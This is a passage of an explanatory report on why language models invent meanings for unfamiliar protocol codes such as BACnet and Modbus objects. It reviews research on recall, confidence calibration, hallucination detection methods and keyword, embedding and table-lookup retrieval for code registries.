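Refusals can also fail to generalize. Brzezinka's results for Gemma-4-12B showed that a model can learn to decline in one subject and continue to guess in another. For example, an assistant that says it does not recognize an obscure athlete's name may still give a definite meaning for object 2150.

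## How do invented meanings differ from errors on familiar material?

A model can also give a wrong meaning for a code it learned in training. The answer looks just like an invented meaning, but rewording the question or letting the model reason can often recover the correct one. If the model never learned the code's meaning, that meaning has to come from an outside source, such as the registry.

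A language model can give a wrong answer about a protocol number in at least four ways, shown here with hypothetical examples. It misrecalls a known meaning if it calls BACnet type 17 a calendar but correctly answers "schedule" when the question is reworded. It miscalculates if it decodes the identifier 838860817 as type 201 instead of 200. It may also repeat a common falsehood from its training text, such as that a Modbus request for register 40001 contains the address 40001. The 4 only marks the kind of register, and the request contains address 0. Finally, it invents a meaning if it calls type 200 a "zone temperature controller" without knowing whose device it is.

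The table shows whether each of five changes can lead the model to the right answer. Entries marked "Expected" are inferences. The others are based on tests of general facts, arithmetic or spelling, because nobody seems to have run this comparison on codes.

| Change | Misrecalled meaning | Misread or miscalculated input | Common falsehood | Invented meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Sometimes (expected) | Sometimes (expected) | Rarely (expected) | Only by luck (expected) |
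| More reasoning | Often | Often | Sometimes (expected) | Rarely |
| Larger model | Not reliably | Somewhat | Unclear | Only if it learned the entry (expected) |
| Better prompt | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes (expected) | Rarely |
| Supplying the table | Usually (expected) | No (expected) | Usually (expected) | Usually (expected) |

The entries on miscalculation are based on the addition and letter-counting tests described earlier, where using commas, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and reasoning step by step each reduced errors. A registry would not help if the model divided incorrectly and got the wrong type, because it would only give the meaning of that type.

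The entries in the column on common falsehoods are guesses. If a mistake appears many times in a model's training data, the model will probably repeat it each time it is asked. But the data may also contain the correction, and reasoning or a warning in the prompt could lead the model to give that instead.

Invented meanings and errors on familiar material can overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes questions about a value missing from a document in the prompt. A model that gives a value anyway has both misread the document and invented an answer.

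### Separating ignorance from error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on two sets of general-knowledge questions. They had each model answer every question six times. They counted the answer as known to the model if all six attempts were right, and as unknown if all six were wrong.

They then put the known questions into new prompts with, for example, an instruction to be accurate, a story with typos, or wrong answers to other questions. The models now got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful.

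The researchers tried to repair the errors by instructing the models to give factual and precise answers regardless of any flaws in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of errors on unknown ones.

The selection of questions explains part of this gap. A model had already answered each known question correctly six times, so almost any change to the prompt might have restored the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later tried a different repair in *HACK*, shifting the model's activations towards those typical of correct answers. This corrected about 13% to 21% of errors on known trivia questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. They had selected the questions in the same way, so this test does not settle how much of the gap comes from selection. Even so, rewording the prompt rarely corrected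 the answer to a question that a model had failed six times, which is the result that matters for an unknown code.

A better prompt can still make a model less likely to invent something. For *PhantomBench* (2026), Jung and Gonen created more than 62,000 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. Six models with 7 to 12 billion weights treated these terms as real 33.4% of the time on average when asked what they meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed. Across all the questions, the rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models and reasoning models often did no better than small ones.

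A technician might therefore do better to ask whether object 2150 exists before asking what it means. This check is unreliable, since ChatGPT identified none of the 100 made-up CVE identifiers as fake when asked whether they were real. Jung and Gonen's more cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real concepts.

### What reasoning can recover

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They then asked four questions without the passage, and counted the fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on every question.

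GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts, and with reasoning this fell to 11% or 12%. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 15% of the facts they had not stored, or up to 20% according to another passage in the paper.

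That small remainder need not be real recall, since the model may have guessed well or worked out the answer from other facts. The test for storage may also have missed something. None of these possibilities helps much with type 200 from an unnamed vendor, because the model has nothing to work the answer out from.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines why reasoning helps models recall simple facts that need no working out. One proposed explanation is that the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. Another is that the reasoning often mentions related facts, which make the right one easier to retrieve. For example, related facts about BACnet could help a model remember that type 17 is a schedule.

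Sometimes a much smaller prompt is enough to correct an error. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token reduced accuracy.

The first token of the answer is also a clue, so a correct continuation does not prove that the model had stored the answer. If the answer were "temperature sensor", the token "temperature" would help even a model that had never seen the code. But for most of the errors that the token corrected, the models could also reach the right answer by reasoning without it, which suggests that they had stored many of these answers.

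When a model lacks the answer, reasoning may mainly change whether it guesses. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared low and high reasoning effort on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer at higher effort, it declined to answer instead. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at higher effort were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Whether reasoning increases or reduces guessing therefore varies by model. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 15% of questions with reasoning and 7.7% without it, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made two other models decline less.

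### Rare facts and larger models

A model may know a fact even if it is rare in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subjects of both the question and its answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on them. Retrieval made accuracy less dependent on the number of such documents.

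Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the leading models now have more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning improved recall more for the rare facts.

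In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. The share that a model had stored but could not recall grew with size, to as much as 33% even with reasoning. A larger model may therefore have learned more codes and still fail to recall many of them.

This leaves some hope that a leading model could find the meaning of object 3012 by reasoning, since its manual is on the open web. But even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably copied and quoted more often than an appendix to a text messenger's manual, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other material. For the spreadsheet behind object 37, a larger model has no advantage unless the spreadsheet was in its training text.

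Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question reversed it. The gap disappeared when the models could pick from a list of answers. A model might similarly recall a code when given its meaning but fail to recall the meaning when given the code. A list of candidate meanings could then help, but if the model never learned the code, the list would only give it more plausible meanings to choose from.

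### Is confidence less reliable on unfamiliar input?

If a model's confidence always dropped when it lacked an answer, users could discount its invented meanings. An early test gave mixed results. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used only trivia to train a model with 52 billion weights to estimate whether it could answer a question. On new trivia, the estimate separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86. On kinds of task outside this training, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic to 0.61 for predicting the last word of a passage.

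The estimates on new tasks were often badly calibrated, mostly because they were too low, so unfamiliar input does not always make a model overconfident. The estimates could also respond sensibly to outside information. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

Newer results are less encouraging. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three medical collections. It measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices.

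| Questions | Correct | AUROC of confidence | Change in accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.78 | +2.4 points |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 0.89 | −1.4 points |
| Specialist | 14.8% | 0.51 | +11.2 points |

Confidence was useless on the questions where outside information helped most. She and colleagues report the same pattern in five much larger models that stated their confidence in words, but the evidence for these is weaker. Scores fell sharply for three of them, for example from 0.84 on the licensing exam to 0.54 on specialist questions for GLM-5.1, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 were already close to chance on the licensing exam. Specialist questions also differ from unknown codes, because a model may have all the facts it needs to answer one and still reason badly.

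Results are similar for questions that are hard because the model lacks facts rather than because they require difficult reasoning. On culturally unfamiliar questions in *MSQA* (2026), most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. On ordinary trivia, by contrast, Sok and colleagues found that uncertainty at the first token predicted errors in all 16 models, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85.

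Training can improve calibration, but the improvement does not always carry over to other kinds of questions. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned good calibration on mathematics but remained poorly calibrated on factual questions. In *CALIBER* (2026), by contrast, a different method that also used mathematics improved calibration on trivia and hard science questions. *CALIBER* treats SimpleQA as a more extreme shift, to be interpreted separately. Bare codes could be an even more extreme shift, but neither paper tested them.

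Models can also be confidently wrong about familiar material. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on facts that the models knew came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Confidence is often less informative on unfamiliar questions, but how far it is off, and even whether it is too high or too low, depends on the model and the task. High confidence does not show that a model has learned the answer.

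### Why the user cannot see the difference

"Type 17 is a calendar" and "type 200 is a zone temperature controller" have the same form, and the text doesn't show whether the model had learned the code.

Strong wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 39% and 49% of those from two Llama models. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the Llama models were about equally accurate regardless of wording.

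Repeating a question doesn't settle whether a wrong answer is an invented meaning or an error on familiar material, because both can recur. On She and colleagues' specialist questions, Qwen2.5-32B often gave the same wrong answer every time. Errors on known facts can be just as persistent, even when the question is reworded. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, compared the high-certainty errors that a model made in two differently worded prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the two sets overlapped by 27%, against about 4% for randomly chosen errors. Rewording a question is still more useful than repeating it. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested 29 models and found that the best-calibrated confidence scores took account of how answers changed between rewordings.

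The researchers who separated ignorance from error needed the right answers to do so. A technician would need the manual to sort the chatbot's answers about object 3012 in the same way, and could then look up the object's meaning directly.

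## How can an invented meaning be detected?

Ordinary software can catch many codes that don't exist. A wrong meaning for a real code is much harder to detect, especially if the model gives the same one every time. Some detection methods need only a few rules about the code, while others need several answers to the same question or access to the model's probabilities or activations.

### Checks against rules and registries

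The simplest checks use only the code itself. A format check tests whether the code has the right pattern, such as the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. A range check tests whether the number is possible. For example, a BACnet instance number cannot be higher than 4,194,303.

Range checks can also expose some invented meanings. ASHRAE leaves BACnet object types 128 to 1023 for others to define, so software can flag any answer that gives type 200 a meaning without naming a vendor. Software can also check whether a reading fits the claimed meaning. If a model calls object 3012 a door contact, which is either open or closed, a reading of 47 rules that out. But if the model had invented "temperature sensor" instead, this check would miss the error, because 47 °C is a plausible temperature.

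A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others. In LOINC codes for laboratory tests, it follows the hyphen, as in 787-2. To calculate it, we double every other digit of 787, starting with the last. If doubling gives a two-digit number, we add its digits together.

| Digit of 787, from the right | Doubled? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes, 14 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 8 | No | 8 |
| 7 | Yes, 14 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

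The total is 18. Adding 2 gives the next multiple of ten, so the check digit is 2. If a model writes 788-2 by mistake, the total is 20 and the check digit should be 0, so software can reject the code without a copy of the registry. This calculation catches every single-digit error, but a number made up at random still has a one in ten chance of passing.

The more complicated check digit in SNOMED CT would have caught nearly all the nonexistent codes in most of the settings that Born and colleagues tested. But no check digit can catch a real code used for the wrong thing, such as the tumor code that GPT-5.2 gave for red cell volume.

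An existence check looks the code up in the registry, so it also catches fakes that have the right format and check digit. Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, built a program that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes and rejects any code missing from the official list. This removed all the nonexistent codes, but about 12% of the codes the program assigned were still wrong for the patient. For example, a note that reads "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" can lead a model to assign the real code for pulmonary embolism. The 12% is only a rough guide, because Yu works for a healthcare company and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one setting, the percentages of GPT-4's codes that were correct and nonexistent add up to 108%.

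When a technician asks about a code, software can check whether the code exists before the model answers. Using the text messenger's list of virtual objects, it could flag object 2150 as missing. Object 3012 would pass because it is on the list, whether the model then described it as a count of missed responses or as a temperature. To catch a wrong meaning, the software would have to compare the model's answer with the entry in the registry.

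### How well registry checks work for software libraries

Programmers have long used similar checks. A software library is a collection of ready-made functions, and its documentation serves as the registry of their names and settings. Static analysis tools examine a program without running it and can flag names that the library doesn't contain.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested static analysis tools on Python programs written by six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open-weight models. The programming problems came from three collections and required the use of libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the programs used library features that do not exist. The tools caught 14% to 85% of these nonexistent features, depending on the model, the tool and the collection.

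The researchers then inspected 600 of the failures by hand to estimate the largest share that any static method could catch. They put the upper limit at 77%, 70.5% and 48.5% for the three collections. The best measured result, 85%, exceeds all three limits because the tools sometimes flagged a faulty program for the wrong reason. In the sample, the two standard tools together flagged 19% to 57% of the failures, but only 4% to 38% for the right reason.

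Some of the misses came from gaps in the registry. For example, the tools could not detect that a function would reject a list of number pairs, because the library's description did not specify what kind of list the function accepts. A manual that gives only "3001–3247" leaves a similar gap. A program could confirm that 3012 is in the range, but it could not check which slave the number refers to unless somebody had also written down the counting rule.

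Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tried restricting the names small models could write to those in the documentation. In one example, this replaced an invented setting with real ones, but the program still did not do what the user had asked. A model limited to real codes could likewise choose the wrong one.

### Agreement between answers

Without a registry, one can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) introduces a measure of this agreement. It is meant for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick tokens, which are called confabulations there.

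The method has three steps. The model answers the question several times, ten in their main experiments. A language model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, so that different wordings of one answer count together. Finally, the software calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more meanings:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

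In the simplest version, each p is the share of the answers in one group. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to the answers, but the two perform about equally well.

Suppose a technician's software asks a model ten times what object 3012 is and gets these made-up results.

| Meaning given | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
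| Error counter | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Pressure | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Valve position | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.28 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. With a cutoff of 1, the software would flag the answer as unreliable. But if all ten answers described 3012 as a temperature, the entropy would be 0 and the software would not flag the wrong meaning.

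The grouping step can also cause false alarms. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Supply air temperature" implies "temperature", but not the reverse, so the software may put them in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model always named the right year for the launch of a television service but only sometimes added the day. The method treated this as uncertainty. A model that always identified object 3012 correctly could get a high score in the same way if only some of its answers mentioned slave 12.

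Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The score was similar for all three model families. The models are now several generations old, and none of the questions involved codes. The method needs no examples of right and wrong answers, which is an advantage for unfamiliar codes because it does not depend on data from similar questions.

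*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is not reliable by itself, because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities used to calculate it.

### When the answers agree but are wrong

Some tests treat agreement as if it were accuracy. Fingerbank's *Measuring LLM Consistency* comes from a company that identifies devices on networks, a task that resembles interpreting codes because the input is structured data. Fingerbank gave seven models ten descriptions of devices, ten times each. It defined the hallucination rate as

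1 − (number of times the most common answer appeared ÷ number of runs),

averaged over the ten descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% and Grok 4.3 scored 18%. By this formula, the mixed answers about object 3012 would have a hallucination rate of 60%, while ten identical wrong answers would have a rate of 0%. Opus 4.6 may have identified every device correctly, but the test can't show that, since it did not compare the answers with the real devices. The report is also inconsistent about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which has a rate of 14% in the table and 8% in the text.

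Identical wrong answers are a particular risk for codes if a model falls back on a default guess, as Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest it does. If a model says an unfamiliar object is a temperature 95% of the time, ten answers will all agree about 60% of the time. More samples would not help much, because if the other 5% of answers all gave one other meaning, the entropy would settle at about 0.2, well below the cutoff of 1.

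In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well several methods detect errors of this kind. They took wrong answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion weights and had each model answer the same question 15 more times. They counted an error as repeated if all the answers had the same meaning, and as varying otherwise. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

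| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other collection | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same collection | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The way Tan and colleagues selected repeated errors almost guaranteed that semantic entropy would score poorly on them, because answers that all agree have an entropy of 0. The drop for the other methods is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

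Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this also holds for codes, comparing answers will catch a smaller share of the errors as models grow. Tan and colleagues did not separate errors on facts the models had learned from those on facts they had not, so the results do not show how often a model would repeat an invented meaning.

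### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities come with the answer, so a detector can use them without querying the model again. It typically averages their logarithms and flags answers with a low average.

Token probabilities are an imperfect test because they depend on wording as well as meaning. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to the right meaning of object 3012, split equally between "missed response counter", "count of missed responses" and "number of failed polls". Each wording then gets only 30%. A strong default guess with one standard wording, such as "temperature", could get a higher probability. In Tan and colleagues' tests, token probabilities were close to useless for detecting repeated errors.

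Another method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as a confidence score. This had an average AUROC of 0.70 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, although it seemed to improve with model size. It also did better than token probabilities on repeated errors. However, stated confidence often failed on She and colleagues' specialist medical questions, and a private code may be even harder because the model has nothing to check its answer against.

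### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Researchers record the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to the labels. For a linear probe, the calculation is

estimated chance of error = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …),

where each a is an activation at one token, each w is a weight learned from the labelled examples, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. As *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) explains, a probe can work before the model answers or after it has processed the answer. Working beforehand would let software stop an invented meaning from reaching the technician.

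In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report a high AUROC, 0.952, for a simple probe tested on three models with about 7 billion weights each. Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. They limit their claims to a controlled set-up with paired examples.

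*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on another collection. The near-perfect scores may mean that the wrong answers in that collection share some feature besides being wrong, such as their style. In both papers, more complex probes were little or no better than simple ones.

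These scores come from probes trained and tested on similar material, but a probe for building controls would probably have to work on codes unlike its training examples. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia and tested them on science, or the reverse, scores for repeated errors fell from 0.75–0.86 to 0.69–0.79. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe on older models also did worse on unfamiliar collections and was less accurate than semantic entropy even on familiar ones.

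In his master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) tested a larger change of task. He trained probes to predict whether programs from four open-weight models would pass their tests. The best single-token probe for each model scored 0.85 to 0.90 on self-contained problems and 0.64 to 0.73 on problems that depend heavily on libraries. Probes trained on the self-contained problems scored 0.58 to 0.65 on the library problems.

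Most of the drop from 0.90 came from the difficulty of the library problems, since even probes trained on them did poorly. Some of these failures may have been impossible to predict, because Miranda-Pena and colleagues traced about a third of the failures they sampled from the same benchmark to ambiguous problems. Changing only the subject mattered much less. When Klassert left one subject, such as cryptography, out of the training data for the library problems, the score on that subject averaged at most about 0.02 below the usual score.

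Programming problems that use a library resemble codes more than self-contained problems do, because the model has to recall names that somebody else chose. The weak results on library problems are a reason for caution, though a program can fail for many reasons besides an invented name. Only Li and colleagues tested a probe on actual security codes, and it added almost nothing to what could be learned from the text of the codes alone.

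### Distance from familiar input

A distance measure can flag unusual input without any labelled errors. Software records the activations for many ordinary inputs, then calculates how far those for a new input lie from the average:

distance² = ((a₁ − m₁) ÷ s₁)² + ((a₂ − m₂) ÷ s₂)² + …

In this formula, m is an activation's average over the ordinary inputs and s is its standard deviation, or typical spread. If an activation has an average of 5 and a spread of 2, a value of 9 adds 4 to the total. The Mahalanobis distance, a common version, also accounts for activations that tend to rise and fall together. An input beyond a chosen distance counts as out-of-distribution.

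A distance measure could help detect a packet format or log layout that the model has rarely seen. It seems less suited to codes, because the input may look ordinary even if the model never learned what the code means. For example, "object 2150 reads 47" differs from "object 3012 reads 47" by only a few digits. A question about the well-known web error 404 could also lie far from the average if it came in a strange layout. None of the detection studies described above tested a distance measure on codes, so it is unknown how well one would work on them.

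### What works through a commercial interface

Most companies use the leading models through an interface that returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations, so they cannot use distance measures or probes on the model itself. They also cannot use semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the activations for a single answer (*ShED-HD*, 2025). These probes would probably miss repeated errors anyway, because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, which misses such errors.

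| Method | What the interface must return | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or registry check | Text | None |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Text, or token probabilities for a finer score | 1 |
| Semantic entropy by counting | Text | About 10, plus grouping |
| Probe on a separate open-weight model | Text | None, but the other model must process the answer |

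The last method can be used when the answering model's activations are unavailable. Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a separate open-weight model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. On repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B in the science collection, such probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87, about the same as or better than a probe on Qwen's own activations.

A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. The second model probably wouldn't know the meaning of a private code either, but a disagreement between the two would still be a warning. If both models tended to guess that the code was a temperature, comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the error.

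At the average costs in Fingerbank's test, ten extra answers would cost about 32 cents from Claude Opus 4.6 and about half a cent from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Checking 1,000 objects this way would cost about $320 with Opus or $5 with Flash-Lite. Opus also took 19 seconds per answer on average, so a technician would wait more than three minutes for ten answers unless the software requested them all at once.

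Grouping the answers takes additional computation. The software compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group until it finds a match, and tests each pair in both directions. Ten identical answers need 18 tests, while ten different ones need up to 90. A small model can run these tests locally, and for meanings as short as "temperature" or "error counter", a list of synonyms might be enough. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical method for estimating semantic entropy with much less computation.

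## Does giving the model the documentation solve the problem?

A manual can supply a meaning the model never learned, whereas detection can only warn that an answer may be wrong. But the manual helps only if the software finds the right entry and the model uses it. Either step can fail, and the usual way of searching documents works much better for prose than for codes.

### Searching by similarity

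Most retrieval systems cut documents into passages and run each one through an embedding model. This produces an embedding, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The software does the same with the user's question, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and puts them in the language model's input. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

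similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and the length of a is √(a₁² + a₂² + …). For example, the similarity between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. Real embeddings contain many more numbers.

This method suits prose because it can match different wordings of the same idea. A technician who writes that a pump "keeps cutting out" can find a passage about intermittent motor shutdowns, although the two share no words. The same tolerance is a weakness with codes. Two passages that are identical except for the numbers 3012 and 3021 will probably have very similar embeddings, even though one concerns slave 12 and the other slave 21. According to the review *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), compressing a passage into one embedding preserves its general subject but often loses rare names and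 serial numbers.

In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models on phrases such as "5 meters". In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", perhaps because of the shared ".5". The models averaged 68% accuracy at identifying which of two measurements was closer to a third, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity depended strongly on shared characters. The object numbers 3012 and 3021 may well have similar embeddings because they contain the same four digits, but the study did not test object numbers.

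Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models chose the right answer 54% of the time on average, and 50% of the time when the numbers had four digits. However, these questions require comparing quantities, while finding object 3012 only requires matching its number, so a model could fail the test and still match codes fairly well.

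*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a small test that is closer to the problem with codes, using ten groups of four nearly identical documents. One example group describes trials of the same drug that differ in year, phase and measured concentration. Embedding search found the right document in a group 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random. The documents were deliberately hard to tell apart, but the rows of a register table are also hard to tell apart.

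Even one near-copy of the right document can make search much less accurate. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested 23 systems that search for program code. The best scored 0.993 when the collection contained no near-copies of the right program, and 0.678 when it contained one.

### Searching for the code itself

Keyword search looks for the words and numbers in the question. BM25, a widely used version, gives more weight to terms that appear in few passages. One common formula for this weight is

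weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the term. Suppose a manual has 1,000 passages, of which 500 contain "object" and one contains "3012". The weight is 0.69 for "object" and 6.50 for "3012", so a match on the number counts more than nine times as much. The developers of a security system described in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) chose BM25 for CVE identifiers because these need exact matches.

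*Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (2026) compares BM25 with embeddings on questions about solar cell research that named a particular paper. BM25, alone or combined with embeddings, found a passage from that paper for 94% to 99% of the questions, while embeddings alone found one for 62% to 68%. The questions contained titles rather than codes, but like questions about codes, they required finding one specific item among many similar ones.

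In that study, putting the paper's title and section at the start of every passage raised the success rate of embedding search on older papers from 42% to 62%. Adding the product name and table heading to each row of a manual might help in the same way. Re-sorting the results with another model, however, lowered the success rate to between 49% and 65%. The questions were about the highest efficiency in the named paper, but the model ranked passages about record efficiencies in other papers higher.

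Embeddings are still useful when the question contains no code. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that in program search, embeddings kept their advantage over keyword search on queries that named no rare identifier, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. A search based on a technician's description of a symptom may therefore need embeddings, while a search for "object 3012" needs an exact match.

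Keyword search can miss a code that is written differently in the document. *LESER* (2025), a paper on product search, gives the example of a docking station listed as both "WD19TB" and "WD-19TB". Similarly, a document might print 3012 as 3,012 or as the hexadecimal number 0BC4. Keyword search would also miss the row that covers 3012 in the text messenger's manual, because that row gives only a range.

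### Looking up an entry by its key

Software can avoid these problems by storing the registry as a table, including any counting rules, and looking up entries by code. Judging from how the methods work, each should return the following for a Modbus model of the text messenger acting as master.

| Method | Object 3012 | Object 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Passages that resemble the question, perhaps about other objects | Passages that resemble the question |
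| Keyword search | Passages containing "object", but no match for 3012 | Passages containing "object", but no match for 2150 |
| Lookup with ranges | Missed responses, slave 12 | Not found |

Telling the model explicitly that a lookup found no entry for a code matters as much as giving it the right entry, because it gives the model a reason to abstain. A similarity search normally returns its closest passages even if none of them is relevant, and the model can use them to invent a meaning.

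In the solar cell benchmark, the system's answers were 70% to 80% accurate when it could query a database of device records by paper title, compared with 40% to 67% when it used text passages found by BM25 or the combined search. The gain came partly from avoiding errors in reading numbers out of the text. Even with the database, at least one answer in five was wrong.

Lookups are also repeatable. *ContextNest* (2026) reports running each of 50 queries 20 times on a collection of artificial documents. Embedding search with a fast, approximate index returned different documents from run to run for 40 of the queries. Keyword search and exact selection always returned the same ones. The approximate index was set to examine few candidates, so a slower search that examined more might have varied less. A repeatable search can still return the same wrong document every time, but someone can then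 reproduce the error and correct it.

A lookup may find more than one entry. If two vendors on the same network both use BACnet type 200, a tool that returns only the first match hides the conflict. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) recommends that a tool return either every match or one match together with the number of matches. Otherwise, the model cannot tell whether the entry it received is the only one.

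Lookups can also miss entries without raising an error. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) warns that a query may run successfully but return incomplete results because it leaves out a necessary link between tables. For example, a query for type 200 that searches only ASHRAE's list will find nothing, even if the vendor's table has an entry. In that case, "not in ASHRAE's list" would be a more accurate result than "does not exist".

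To build the table, somebody has to turn "3001–3247, by slave ID" into a range and a rule, and an error in either would affect every answer that uses it.

### Tools that read the equipment

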